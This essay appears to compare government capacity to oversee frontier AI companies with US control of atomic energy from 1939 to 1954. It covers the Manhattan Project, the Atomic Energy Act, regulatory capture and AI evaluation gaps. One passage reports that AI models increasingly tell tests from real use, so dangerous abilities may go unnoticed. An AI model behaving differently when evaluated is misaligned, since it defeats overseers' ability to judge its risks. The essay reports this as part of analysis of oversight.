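# Government capacity to understand and oversee frontier AI companies, compared with the atomic age

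## What a government needs in order to understand an industry

Frontier AI companies build general-purpose AI models that are among the most capable of their time. A government that wants to oversee these companies has to judge products that their makers understand far better than any official does. Governments faced a similar problem in the early atomic age, when they had to control a new and dangerous technology that very few people understood.

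The United States government owned the atomic bomb in 1945, whereas private companies own the most capable AI models in 2026. The government had ordered and paid for the bomb through the Manhattan Project, and it owned the main plants and the bomb material, even where companies and universities handled daily operations. AI companies built their models largely with private money, and governments learn much of what they know about the models from the companies.

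### Fissile material and reactors

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. About 0.7 per cent of it is a slightly lighter form, uranium-235, which both the bomb and the reactor depend on. When a neutron, one of the particles in the core of an atom, strikes the core of a uranium-235 atom, the core can split in two. This splitting, called fission, releases energy and two or three more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction.

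If on average exactly one of those neutrons causes another fission, the reaction runs steadily, as in a reactor, where the heat can make steam to drive a turbine. If two do, the number of fissions doubles at each step. Eighty doublings are enough to split about a kilogram of uranium, which takes roughly a millionth of a second in a bomb.

Material that can sustain such a reaction is called fissile, and obtaining it is the hardest part of making a bomb. One method is to enrich uranium by raising its share of uranium-235, typically to between 3 and 5 per cent for a power station and to around 90 per cent for a weapon. Uranium-235 and the more common uranium-238 behave almost identically in chemical reactions and differ in weight by little more than one per cent, so an enrichment plant has to repeat a very slight separation many times, and the early plants were enormous. The other method is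 to make plutonium in a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium within days. Plutonium is also fissile, and because it is a different element, chemists can extract it from the used fuel.

A reactor can therefore produce bomb material as well as electricity. Its core can also melt if the cooling fails, because used fuel keeps giving off heat after the chain reaction stops. A government that lets private firms run reactors has to watch for both problems.

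### Frontier models

A frontier model is a large piece of software whose abilities nobody programmed line by line. Its core is a neural network, made up of layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of varying strength. The strengths are numbers called weights, and a large model has many billions of them.

Training sets the weights. A language model predicts the next fragment of a text, a program compares the prediction with the real text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce the error. After many repetitions, the network holds patterns it can use for translation, programming or chemistry, although engineers did not add those subjects individually. A second stage, post-training, refines the model for particular tasks and for the conduct the company wants. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review originally mandated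 by governments, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. It also finds that recent gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing power when a model is used.

That second finding makes it harder to regulate by size. Ball (2025) pointed out in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that many legal thresholds were drafted before such methods became important and would have missed models that were plainly at the frontier. Companies also change models after release, in some cases almost weekly.

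A company can release a model in two main ways. It can keep the weights on its own computers and let customers send in requests, which allows it to monitor use and withdraw the model. Or it can publish the weights for anyone to download, after which nobody can recall them, as Bengio and colleagues note. A company can also use a model internally for as long as it likes before the public hears of it.

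An aircraft designer can calculate the load on a wing before anyone builds it, but nobody can yet calculate what an AI model will be able to do before it is trained. Training makes the model better at its training tasks, and sometimes also produces abilities that its developers did not predict. Examining the trained model's inner workings doesn't settle what it can do, because researchers still understand them poorly. Developers therefore test it on tasks such as breaking into a practice computer network. Success shows that the model has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks it, since a better-worded request or an extra tool might have brought success.

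Bengio and colleagues describe a related weakness they call the "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in the world. They add that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use, so a dangerous ability may go unnoticed. In 2025 several companies released models with additional safeguards because, even with full access to their own products, they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

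### State capacity, information asymmetry and regulatory capture

State capacity is a government's practical ability to find out what it needs to know and carry out what it decides. A government can easily pass a law against contaminated medicines, for example, but to enforce it, the government must know where the factories are, employ chemists who can recognise contamination, and be able to pay for a laboratory.

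In *State Capacity as Power*, Lindvall and Teorell (2016) single out roughly the same resources: information, human capital (the quality of the state's staff) and revenue. They define capacity more exactly than everyday usage does, as the strength of the causal link between a policy and the outcome the state wants from it. The resources strengthen that link. Because nobody can observe a causal link directly, Lindvall and Teorell propose measuring the resources and multiplying the measures together.

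Lindvall and Teorell propose multiplying a state's money, staff and information to estimate what it can do. Suppose a medicines agency scores 0.9 out of 1 for money, 0.9 for staff and 0.1 for information. The average is 0.63, but the product is 0.08. On this view, a state's weakest resource largely determines what it can do, and it cannot make up for ignorance by spending more. The formula is based on an analogy with factory production, and real agencies can trade one resource for another to some extent. But Lindvall and Teorell are surely right that skilled administration takes time to build, and a government that discovers late that it needs experts cannot simply buy a working department.

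The definition covers only outcomes that a government intends. An administration that prefers to leave an industry alone may look weak to outsiders when it is only unwilling to act.

Information asymmetry means that the firm knows much more about its product than the overseer does. The Boeing 737 MAX is an example. Two of these airliners crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilot. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, describes a 2012 simulator test in which a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the software activated unexpectedly, and judged the result catastrophic. Federal guidelines assume that pilots respond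 within four seconds.

Four Boeing employees who knew of the test also had authority to act on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The staff found no evidence that any of them told the FAA about it, and the law did not require Boeing to do so. The FAA had inspectors and the right to demand many documents, but it could not request the test result because it did not know the result existed.

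When a firm knows more than its regulator, the gap can shape the regulator's behaviour even if everyone is honest. *The regulation and self-regulation of a complex industry* presents a formal model in which officials struggle to build expertise. In the model, the firm has most of the knowledge about the effects of different policies, and the agency can learn only by monitoring the firm's attempts to regulate itself. A legislature must decide whether to give power to an agency that depends heavily on the industry it is supposed to control.

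Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, through money, personnel or dependence on the industry's information. The House committee's staff used the term to describe the FAA's failure over the 737 MAX. They reported cases in which FAA managers, at Boeing's urging, overruled the agency's technical experts who had judged Boeing designs potentially unsafe.

Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, think people allege capture far too freely. Their definition requires an industry to have deliberately and repeatedly turned regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. They say anyone alleging capture should give a falsifiable account of the public interest, show that policy moved away from it, and show that the industry sought the shift and plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. Showing that firms had a motive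 or benefited is not enough. The case that comes closest to meeting their standard is the Civil Aeronautics Board, a defunct agency that controlled entry to the American airline market, but even there they regard proof of the last point as elusive.

By that standard, the committee's best evidence is that the agency's managers overruled experts at Boeing's request. The agency never heard the result of the ten-second test, so the test does not show it taking Boeing's side. The remedy for that problem is a duty to disclose, which would do little for an agency whose managers defer to the firm anyway.

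Capture also comes in degrees. Carpenter and Moss call it weak when industry influence reduces the benefits of regulation but the public is still better off than with no regulation, and strong when the public would be better off abolishing or replacing the arrangement. They also warn that firms can use their influence to loosen rules as well as to get rules that keep out competitors. A captured regulator may still have a large staff, extensive records and strong legal powers, but use them to serve the industry rather than the public.

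### Four questions for comparing the two histories

Four questions make it possible to compare an atomic agency in 1947 with an AI testing centre in 2026:

- Access: what can officials see? This covers documents, sites, staff and the product itself, and whether officials see them by right or by the firm's permission.
- Expertise: can they interpret it? A government may hold every relevant file and employ nobody who can tell which one matters.
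- Means of testing: can they check it without the firm? Medicines regulators rely heavily on trials that manufacturers pay for, but they can inspect the trial sites and reanalyse the data.
- Authority: can they act on it? Officials may have power to refuse a licence, halt production or recall a product, or they may only have power to ask.

This division into four questions was made for this comparison and does not come from the scholarly literature, though it overlaps with it. Expertise is close to what Lindvall and Teorell call human capital. Access and means of testing both supply information, and testing also costs money. Authority belongs more with the instruments a state uses than with its resources. Lindvall and Teorell cite d'Arcy and Nistotskaya's argument that states need both "teeth" and "eyes", and three of the four questions here concern the "eyes".

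Research on how states gather information has mostly focused on subjects other than companies. *The Lay of the Land* (Brambor, Goenaga and colleagues, 2020), for instance, studies how states gather and process information about themselves, their territories and their populations. A state can be excellent at counting people and mapping land without knowing what a company has on its servers.

A government can have some of the four without the others, as the FAA's dealings with Boeing show. In March 2016, during work on the 737 MAX, two senior Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave the MCAS software more power to move the stabiliser, the tail surface that tilts the nose up or down. Within hours Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the FAA agreed. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, the officials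 who agreed did not learn of the redesign until after the first crash. They had full authority to refuse Boeing's request, but without that knowledge they had no grounds to. The agency also had the power to ground the whole fleet, which it did in March 2019, three days after the second crash.

By contrast, the FAA specialists who reviewed the lightning protection on another Boeing aircraft, the 787, had the information and skill to object. Their own managers overruled them, so more access would not have helped.

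People disagree about how much more governments need in order to understand the frontier AI industry. Ball argues that because only a few firms build frontier systems, the law can keep track of them without a massive near-term increase in state capacity. That seems right about finding the companies, which is easier than in an industry with thousands of small producers, but finding them does not give officials access. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, a July 2026 article from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes access as something each company grants at its own discretion, under a non-disclosure agreement and for one release at a time. Two of its three writers had been senior AI officials at the National Security Agency and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, so they knew the government's side of the arrangement.

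They considered people who can test frontier models in a scientifically valid way to be the scarcest resource, and saw that expertise concentrating in private firms. These people also lack a settled science of measurement. Models reach the maximum score on existing tests, results are reported without their uncertainty, and a certificate describes the system on the day it was tested, though customers may be using a different one a month later.

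## 1939 to 1946: the state builds the bomb

At the start of 1939 the United States government knew almost nothing about nuclear fission, which two chemists in Berlin had discovered a few weeks earlier. Most of the people in America who understood it worked in universities, and several had fled Europe. By August 1945 the government had a bomb, largely because it had borrowed scientists from universities and hired companies to build and run the plants.

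### From the Einstein letter to the Army

Physicists tried to keep fission secret before the government did. In the spring of 1939 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian émigré, and a few colleagues asked others in the field to stop publishing on it. Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, which the Army released in August 1945, reports that leading American and British physicists agreed. The French physicist Frédéric Joliot refused, and publication continued for about another year.

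Szilard then helped Albert Einstein write to President Roosevelt. Einstein warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and said he believed Germany was supporting the research. Alexander Sachs, an economist and friend of Roosevelt, told him this in October 1939. Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money. A second conversation over breakfast persuaded him, according to *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official Department of Energy history.

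Roosevelt appointed a Uranium Committee under Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards. In February 1940, the government spent its first money on uranium research, $6,000 for materials for experiments at Columbia University. Private foundations still paid for most of the research.

The effort became more serious under Vannevar Bush, who ran the Carnegie Institution, a private research body in Washington. In June 1940 he persuaded Roosevelt to create a committee for military science with its own funds, and a year later he became head of a larger Office of Scientific Research and Development and reported directly to the president. Bush could now pay for research, but he still had to find out whether a bomb was practical, so he asked the National Academy of Sciences twice in 1941. Its first panel, under the Chicago physicist Arthur Compton, thought a bomb would not be ready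 before 1945, and its second could not promise any immediate use.

The missing argument came from Britain's MAUD Committee, a group of scientists whom the government had asked to study whether a bomb was possible. Bush received a draft of their report in July 1941. They calculated that about ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make an enormous explosion, and that a bomb small enough for existing aircraft could be ready in roughly two years. Bush asked Compton's panel to check their calculations. The panel estimated the critical mass, the least material that will explode, at between two and 100 kilograms. That range was too wide for designing a factory, but it supported the British claim that a bomb was possible. Roosevelt approved the panel's findings in January 1942 with a handwritten note to Bush: "I think you had best keep this in your own safe."

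By then the work needed builders, so in the summer of 1942 the Army Corps of Engineers took charge of construction and set up the Manhattan Engineer District, with its first headquarters in New York. Its commander, Colonel James Marshall, knew no nuclear physics and moved cautiously. In September the Army gave charge of the whole project to Leslie Groves, an engineer who had overseen the building of the Pentagon. Within two days he had secured the site in Tennessee that Marshall had hesitated to buy.

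### The contracts

The Army could buy land and build on it, but it had nobody who could run a chemical works of this kind. Groves therefore kept the facilities under government ownership and had companies and universities run them day to day.

The government began by acquiring the sites. *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson* (1945) lists about 59,000 acres at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 430,000 at Hanford in Washington state, each with a government-owned town. DuPont, the chemical manufacturer that built and ran Hanford, worked for about nine months under only an informal letter of agreement before it and the government wrote a full description of the job, according to the B Reactor Museum Association's *1943 Memorandum for the Construction of Hanford*.

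DuPont worked under a cost-plus-fixed-fee contract, which meant the government repaid its costs and paid it a fee agreed in advance. This suited plants that nobody had built before, because no firm could sensibly have quoted a price for them. Unlike a fee set as a percentage of costs, the fixed fee gave DuPont no reason to spend more than it needed to, though it gave the company little reason to save money either.

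The government also took on the contractors' risk of loss. In December 1942 Bush, in *Report on Present Status and Future Program on Atomic Fission Bombs*, asked for authority to protect them against any loss arising from the work. He cited a very unlikely accident that could destroy all life over a large area, and the more ordinary risk that people would claim years later that the plant had harmed them. DuPont wanted this protection in writing from the highest level of government. Groves recalled, in an excerpt in Isegoria's *Ever-present in our thinking was the sad example*, that Roosevelt initialled a letter from Bush on the subject and that DuPont received a copy.

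DuPont's fee was one dollar. Critics had accused the company of profiteering in the First World War, and its managers did not want to be accused of it again. They would apparently have taken nothing, but the contract legally needed a fee. After Japan surrendered, the government paid the dollar early, and its auditors objected because the contract had not run its full term.

DuPont also gave the government its patents on the work and promised to leave the bomb business after the war. The Manhattan District's *General Patents*, part of the project's internal history, records a presidential directive to control the project through patents. Officials put a clause assigning patent rights to the government in all later contracts and began renegotiating the earlier ones, so DuPont sacrificed less than its promises suggest. A firm that kept a key patent could have charged for atomic energy after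 the war or obstructed it.

The chemical companies Union Carbide and Tennessee Eastman operated the two main uranium plants at Oak Ridge. The University of Chicago ran the Metallurgical Laboratory, where physicists designed the reactors. It also agreed, somewhat reluctantly, to run a pilot plutonium plant in Tennessee, because DuPont lacked the expertise to do it alone. The University of California held the contract for Los Alamos in New Mexico, where scientists designed the bomb. These arrangements were the origin of the contractor-operated laboratory, which the government owns and funds but a company or university runs. Most American national laboratories still work this way.

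Gosling puts the project's total cost at about $2.2 billion. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* itemises spending to the end of 1945 and reaches a somewhat lower total. Most of the money went into making fissile material. According to Nuclear Secrecy Blog's breakdown of the Brookings figures, 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge, which enriched uranium, and 21 per cent to Hanford, which produced plutonium. Los Alamos, which designed the weapon, received 4 per cent.

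| Site or plant | Purpose | Operator | Estimate, December 1942 | Spending to end of 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K-25, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion | Union Carbide | $150 million | $512 million |
| Y-12, Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium with magnets | Tennessee Eastman | $10 million, for a small plant | $478 million |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | DuPont | $100 million | $390 million |
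| Los Alamos | Designing the bomb | University of California | No separate estimate | $74 million |

The two columns are not exactly comparable, because the estimates are mostly for construction and the later figures include operation. Even so, Bush told Roosevelt's advisers in 1942 to expect a total cost of about $400 million, and the actual cost was around five times that.

The usual figure for the workforce at its peak is about 125,000, which Nuclear Secrecy Blog (2013) traces to the project's employment records. In April 1945 Groves counted 79,000 construction workers and operators at Oak Ridge. Los Alamos had about 6,100 employees, and Hanford, where construction was nearly over, had about 6,500.

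### Checking what the scientists said

The government owned the project but did not always know what was happening inside it. In November 1942 Groves and the project's scientific committee discovered that Compton was building the first experimental reactor under the stands of a Chicago stadium without having told them. It took Groves several days, and advice from other physicists, to decide that the experiment posed little danger to the city.

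Groves had spent his career on large building sites, so he could judge some of what scientists told him without any physics. In October, several people at the Metallurgical Laboratory said they could design and build the plutonium plant themselves with 50 to 100 junior engineers and draughtsmen. Groves thought this absurd, as he recalled in a passage that Isegoria reprints, and the construction force at Hanford later reached 45,000.

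Choosing between rival ways of making the explosive was harder. Each method was backed by a laboratory that believed in it. In May 1942 the scientific leaders could not choose one and recommended pursuing all four. Groves dropped the centrifuge method in November, then appointed a committee of engineers under Warren Lewis of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to review the others.

Lewis worked with three colleagues, all from DuPont, while a fifth member, from Standard Oil, was ill. According to the historians at Y-12, the Oak Ridge plant, the group reviewed gaseous diffusion in New York on 23 November, then went to Chicago on Thanksgiving and Berkeley two days later. The Chicago laboratory had written a long "Feasibility Report" for their visit, as Smyth's chapter *Metallurgical Project in 1942* notes, so part of their evidence came from the people under review. But they also questioned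 the scientists and saw the equipment. One member, Crawford Greenewalt, watched on 2 December as the Chicago reactor produced the first self-sustaining chain reaction.

The committee assumed that, to meet the Army's needs, a programme had to make 25 kilograms of uranium-235 or 15 kilograms of plutonium a month, and asked which method could reach that rate. They ranked gaseous diffusion first. This method pumps uranium gas through thousands of fine barriers that let slightly more of the lighter atoms through. They thought plutonium was less certain but might give the earliest result. They were unimpressed by the magnetic method that the physicist Ernest Lawrence was promoting at Berkeley. They calculated that it would need at least 22,000 separating tanks to make a kilogram a day, and they proposed a plant of only 110 tanks to provide research samples.

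James Conant, a chemist and Bush's deputy on the project, disagreed. A diffusion plant would deliver no enriched uranium until the whole plant was running, whereas a magnetic plant could start production a few tanks at a time. Officials settled on a larger magnetic plant than the committee wanted. The diffusion plant went for more than a year without a usable barrier, and Groves reduced it to supplying partly enriched material. The magnetic plant did the final enrichment for the Hiroshima bomb. If officials had adopted the committee's ranking, they would probably have had no uranium bomb in August 1945. The committee did better on plutonium, which fuelled the first test explosion that July.

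By present standards the committee had a clear conflict of interest. Groves was trying to recruit DuPont, and he put its engineers on the committee partly for that reason. He told the company to begin design and construction on 1 December, before the project's scientific leaders had considered the committee's findings. Still, the DuPont engineers had some reason to judge the plutonium scheme strictly, since their firm would have to make it work. The company had already told Groves that the chances of mass production by 1945 were low. Having several sets of experts with different interests protected the government, as did having officials such as Conant who knew enough to overrule any of them.

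DuPont's engineers were also a useful check on the physicists. They had built the first Hanford reactor with many more fuel tubes than the design required, although some scientists had complained that the engineers were too cautious. When the reactor started up in September 1944, its power began to fall after a few hours, and it eventually shut down because xenon, a gas that forms during fission, was absorbing the neutrons. The engineers overcame the effect by loading the extra tubes.

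### Congress and Truman

Congress paid for all this, but most of its members did not know what the money was for. The first $85 million came from Army construction funds. Bush then asked Roosevelt to let the Army's chief engineer sign contracts for more money than he had, and to seek the rest from Congress in 1943.

In *Memorandum for the Secretary of War*, Patterson (1945), the War Department's second-ranking civilian, described how the department funded the project in secret. The money came from appropriations for the Corps of Engineers and a fund called "Expediting Production". When the department needed more, he and General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, told a House subcommittee in closed session that a secret project accounted for the large sums. In February 1945 Patterson told another subcommittee that the project had cost $1.2 billion so far and declined to answer several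 questions, and none of the members objected.

Albert Engel, a Republican congressman from Michigan on the subcommittee for military spending, objected. He had heard stories of waste and wanted to see the plants. Patterson, who had talked him out of a visit the year before, now met with him, Groves and two other congressmen. Patterson told the congressmen that he did not know the nature of the project himself, but that distinguished scientists and capable companies stood behind it. Engel said he would demand an investigation unless he learned more. Patterson recommended showing him a rough breakdown of spending on land, roads and housing, which he thought would satisfy Engel "for the time being". He also suggested letting two senators and two congressmen tour the main sites.

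Groves named seven members of Congress, out of 531, whom Roosevelt had allowed the department to inform of the project's general purpose: four senators and the three leading figures in the House. In Statecraft's interview *How to Hide the Manhattan Project*, a guest describes how the leaders got $800 million through Congress while only a handful of their colleagues knew about the project. Speaker Sam Rayburn once saw one of them talking to a reporter, so he took the reporter aside and asked him, as a good American, not to print the story.

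Harry Truman was outside that circle. As a senator he led a committee investigating waste in the war effort, and in June 1943 he asked about the Hanford plant, near Pasco. Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, told him it was part of a very important secret development, and Truman stopped asking. Nobody briefed him after he became vice president in January 1945, although his predecessor, Henry Wallace, had belonged to the small group that set atomic policy. Truman became president on 12 April, and Stimson and Groves gave him his first full briefing on 25 April, in a 45-minute meeting. By then, Soviet intelligence had been receiving reports on the project for almost three years.

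Gosling calls the secrecy "a blessing in disguise" because it let Groves make decisions with little regard for peacetime politics. But it also left Congress unable to tell whether the project was well run, and Engel's questions about waste were reasonable given the $1.2 billion involved.

### The scientists' dissent

By the spring of 1945 the Chicago scientists had finished most of their work and had begun to worry about how the bomb would be used. Stimson had formed an Interim Committee of officials and scientific administrators to advise on the bomb, with a panel of four physicists: Compton, Lawrence, Enrico Fermi and Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos. On 31 May, mostly over lunch, they discussed Lawrence's idea of demonstrating the bomb to Japan first. They rejected it because the bomb might fail, or the Japanese might shoot down the plane or move American prisoners into the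 area. The next day the committee heard from executives of DuPont, Tennessee Eastman, Westinghouse and Union Carbide, who helped convince it that the Soviet Union was three to ten years behind in building production plants.

Compton told his Chicago staff about the committee's conclusions on 2 June. A group that included Szilard and was led by the physicist James Franck replied with the Franck report, which argued that bombing Japan without first demonstrating the weapon in an uninhabited place would make an arms race inevitable, and that only international control could stop one. Stimson had already gone to Truman on 6 June with the recommendation to bomb without warning. The four physicists then considered Franck's argument and concluded that no technical demonstration would make Japan surrender. The Interim Committee agreed on 21 June.

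The dissenters got an answer from colleagues who understood the physics as well as they did. But the dissenters were asking officials to reverse a recommendation that had already gone to the president, and they had no part in the discussions, to which the companies' executives had been invited.

Szilard tried to go around the committee. In July he and 69 colleagues in Chicago signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had seen detailed surrender terms and refused them. Szilard sent it through official channels at Compton's request, and it reached Groves. Groves held it until 1 August, five days before the bombing of Hiroshima, then passed it to Stimson's office. Truman almost certainly never saw it.

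### How much the government understood

In 1945 the American state understood the atomic bomb in the sense that Groves and Bush could demand any document, enter any building and stop any plant, but very few officials knew much about it. In March 1942 Bush told the president that only five people were considering general policy (*Bush's Letter to Roosevelt*). Two of them, Bush and Conant, were scientists on loan from private institutions. Researchers in university laboratories and engineers at companies had the detailed knowledge, and secrecy rules kept many of them from learning about each other's work.

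Parts of the government did not always know about each other's work, either. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the project, but a Navy physicist, Philip Abelson, continued to develop his own method of enriching uranium. Groves was not up to date on it until Oppenheimer wrote to him in April 1944, when the Oak Ridge plants were in serious trouble. Groves then had a larger version of Abelson's plant built there in a hurry, to feed the magnetic plant. Officials also did not know how far Germany had got, though fear of a German bomb drove the whole effort. In December 1942 Bush thought the Germans might be as much as a year ahead. In fact, Germany made little progress toward a weapon during the war.

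During the war, the government had plenty of money and the authority to put the right people to work on the bomb, but much of that depended on the emergency. Greenewalt, quoted by the Nuclear Museum, said that once the president's wishes were clear, taking the job became "a question of patriotic duty". More than 10,000 workers left soon after Japan's surrender, a large share of them from operations at Oak Ridge, and the workforce kept shrinking until late 1946 while Congress argued over who should control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave control to a new civilian commission, which took over the plants and contracts in January 1947 and had to persuade enough of the experts to stay.

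## 1946 to 1954: government monopoly under the Atomic Energy Act

After Japan's surrender, nearly everyone in Washington agreed that the government should keep control of atomic energy, but they argued for almost a year over whether soldiers or civilians should run it and how free scientists should be to publish.

### The May-Johnson and McMahon bills

The War Department had a bill ready by October 1945, and Representative Andrew May and Senator Edwin Johnson introduced it. The bill would have created a powerful commission to control all sources of atomic energy and carry out the research. Gosling writes that Lawrence, Fermi and Oppenheimer accepted it, but that many scientists in Chicago and Oak Ridge thought it would keep the military in charge of their work in peacetime. They especially disliked the penalty of ten years in prison and a $100,000 fine for breaking security rules.

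Truman asked Congress for a law along these lines. But the bill would have made it hard for a president to remove the commissioners, and he privately withdrew his support in November, according to the Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* (2004), a study of how Congress oversaw atomic energy. By then Brien McMahon, a first-term Democratic senator from Connecticut, had persuaded the Senate to create a special committee on atomic energy with himself as chairman. In December he introduced a rival bill for a civilian commission whose members the president could remove.

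McMahon's bill originally had a section on "Dissemination of Information" that called for releasing technical knowledge "with the utmost liberality", according to Wikipedia's *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*. In February 1946 Canada detained suspected members of a Soviet spy ring, and by the summer Congress had replaced that section with one called "Control of Information". Truman signed the law on 1 August. The scientists had won civilian control, but the law allowed the death penalty for giving away atomic secrets with intent to injure the United States, a harsher penalty than the one they had fought in the May-Johnson bill.

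### Provisions of the Act

The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), with five full-time civilian members. The president appointed them with the Senate's consent and could remove them for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The commission could hire staff and set their pay outside the usual civil service rules when it thought this necessary, which helped it compete with universities and companies for scientists.

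The Atomic Energy Act made the government the sole owner of fissile material and of any plant able to make enough of it for a bomb within a reasonable time. Researchers could borrow small amounts of the material, which the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) could take back. Companies could run the plants under contract, as they had during the war, but they had to file reports and submit to frequent inspections. Anyone who bought or sold uranium ore after it was mined needed a licence.

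Congress also abolished patents on inventions that were useful only for weapons or for producing fissile material, and promised to compensate the owners. Anyone who made such an invention had to describe it to the AEC, generally within 60 days. If a patent on civilian atomic energy was important enough, the AEC could let other firms use it for a reasonable royalty. The Manhattan Project had acquired patents through its wartime contracts, but the new rules also covered inventors who had never signed such a contract.

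No commercial atomic energy industry existed yet, and companies could not at first get the licence they needed to start one. Before the AEC could issue any licence, it had to send the president a report on the social, political, economic and international effects of the proposed use. The president then had to send the report to Congress, which had 90 days to consider it.

The Act also introduced a category called Restricted Data, which covers all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using that material to generate power. The only exception is data that the AEC has decided is safe to publish. Restricted Data is secret from the moment it exists, whoever produces it, whereas other government information becomes secret only when an official classifies it. On a literal reading, a professor who works out a bomb design at home from published physics has therefore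 created a secret he may not share.

On paper, the AEC had about as much access and authority as a government can give an agency. It owned the product, it could summon witnesses and demand documents, and the law barred competitors. Representative Clare Boothe Luce told the House that many members disliked these "vast dictatorial domestic powers" but were afraid to do without them.

### The AEC and the bodies that watched it

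The AEC took over the atomic program from the Army on 1 January 1947 under David Lilienthal, who had run the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government electricity and flood-control agency. According to *Atomic Shield*, the AEC's official history (Hewlett and Duncan, 1972), the headquarters had comfortable space for no more than 350 people, and the general manager, Carroll Wilson, liked the limit because it gave him an argument against hiring more. Most of the expertise was in the laboratories and plants, which the AEC owned and contractors ran.

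Government ownership of a plant did not give Wilson full control over the people working there. General Electric had taken over running Hanford from DuPont, and he thought the company was putting too much effort into power reactor research, which interested it, and too little into Hanford's production problems. He wanted to take a hard line, but his scientific advisers recommended explaining the government's plans to the company first.

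Those advisers were the General Advisory Committee, nine civilians appointed by the president. The committee met at least four times a year and chose Oppenheimer as its chairman. Its members also included Conant, Fermi and Isidor Rabi, another Nobel Prize-winning physicist. Their role was only to advise, but over one weekend in March 1947 they went through almost every part of the AEC's work and ranked its priorities, putting weapons at Los Alamos first and a better process for extracting plutonium second. Hewlett and Duncan call their opinions at the time "almost overriding", because the commissioners were new and the Senate had not yet confirmed them.

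The AEC had to keep the armed forces' Military Liaison Committee fully informed about anything the committee considered relevant to military uses, and the committee had to tell the AEC about the services' own atomic work. If the committee thought the AEC was harming the services' interests, it could complain to the secretaries of war and the navy, who could take the dispute to the president.

The Act created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy (JCAE), made up of nine senators and nine representatives, and required the AEC to keep it "fully and currently informed". All bills on atomic energy went to the JCAE, and it could summon witnesses and hire its own experts. It had about 20 staff on average, according to the Congressional Research Service, when most standing committees were limited to four professionals and six clerks. Only seven members of Congress were officially told the purpose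 of the Manhattan Project during the war, but the Act gave 18 members a legal right to know what the AEC, its successor, was doing. The 9/11 Commission suggested the JCAE as a model for overseeing intelligence, and some people now propose a similar committee for AI.

The arrangement gave Congress knowledge of the programme but concentrated it in the JCAE. Other committees could not see Restricted Data, so their members had little means of checking the JCAE's assurances that the programme was sound. The Congressional Research Service also argues that the JCAE became one of the most powerful committees in congressional history because of personalities and circumstances, not the wording of the Act.

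### The missing bombs

The new AEC commissioners spent their first three months finding out what they owned. On 3 April 1947 they went to the White House to tell Truman. Lilienthal handed him a short report stating that the supply of atomic bombs was very small. The AEC had left the number blank because it thought the figure too sensitive to write down, so Lilienthal said it aloud. Hewlett and Duncan write that Truman was visibly shocked. He then read that none of the bombs was assembled. There were probably enough parts for about seven.

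The civilian teams that knew how to assemble bombs had broken up, and the Army had not finished training replacements. Some essential parts were scarce. The Hanford reactors were in precarious condition, and the process for extracting plutonium wasted large amounts of uranium. Oak Ridge was producing uranium-235 very well, but the only bomb design that used it was the extremely inefficient type dropped on Hiroshima.

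For 20 months, the president could have ordered anyone in the project to count the stockpile for him. That access and authority had not been enough, because nobody with both the technical knowledge and the duty to report to him had put the facts together. The commissioners and their advisers did so within months, and they could also explain the stockpile's size, which was more useful than the count. Wilson extended the contract for Los Alamos and made plans to test new weapons. The AEC later approved new reactors at Hanford, and by the end of 1950 the country had about 300 bombs.

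Even McMahon, who had just become chairman of the JCAE, said in a January 1949 speech that he did not know how many bombs the country had or how fast it was making them. He could therefore vote on the AEC's plans for expanding production without knowing how much it had already produced. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *U.S. Nuclear Stockpile Secrecy* (2010), he also pointed out that the United States had never before tried to keep secrets on such a scale in peacetime.

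### The hydrogen bomb dispute

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, and some American scientists and officials wanted to respond with a much larger weapon, the hydrogen bomb, which they called the "Super". An ordinary atomic bomb would heat deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, until its nuclei fused and released energy. The designers also expected to need tritium, a rarer form of hydrogen made in reactors. Producing it would use neutrons that could otherwise make plutonium for ordinary bombs.

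The AEC asked the General Advisory Committee (1949) whether to begin an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. Eight of the nine members met on 29 and 30 October and consulted generals, intelligence staff and a senior State Department official. They thought a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years. They also warned that only a full test could show whether a design worked, and that the bomb's power was limited only by what an aircraft or ship could carry.

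None of the eight supported the all-out effort. Six, including Oppenheimer and Conant, wrote that the country should never build the bomb because it might become a weapon of genocide. Fermi and Rabi also condemned it, but wanted to invite other countries to join a pledge not to develop it, and thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by any country that broke the pledge. In the same report, the eight asked for more fissile material and for atomic weapons that armies could use on the battlefield, so they did not oppose nuclear weapons in general.

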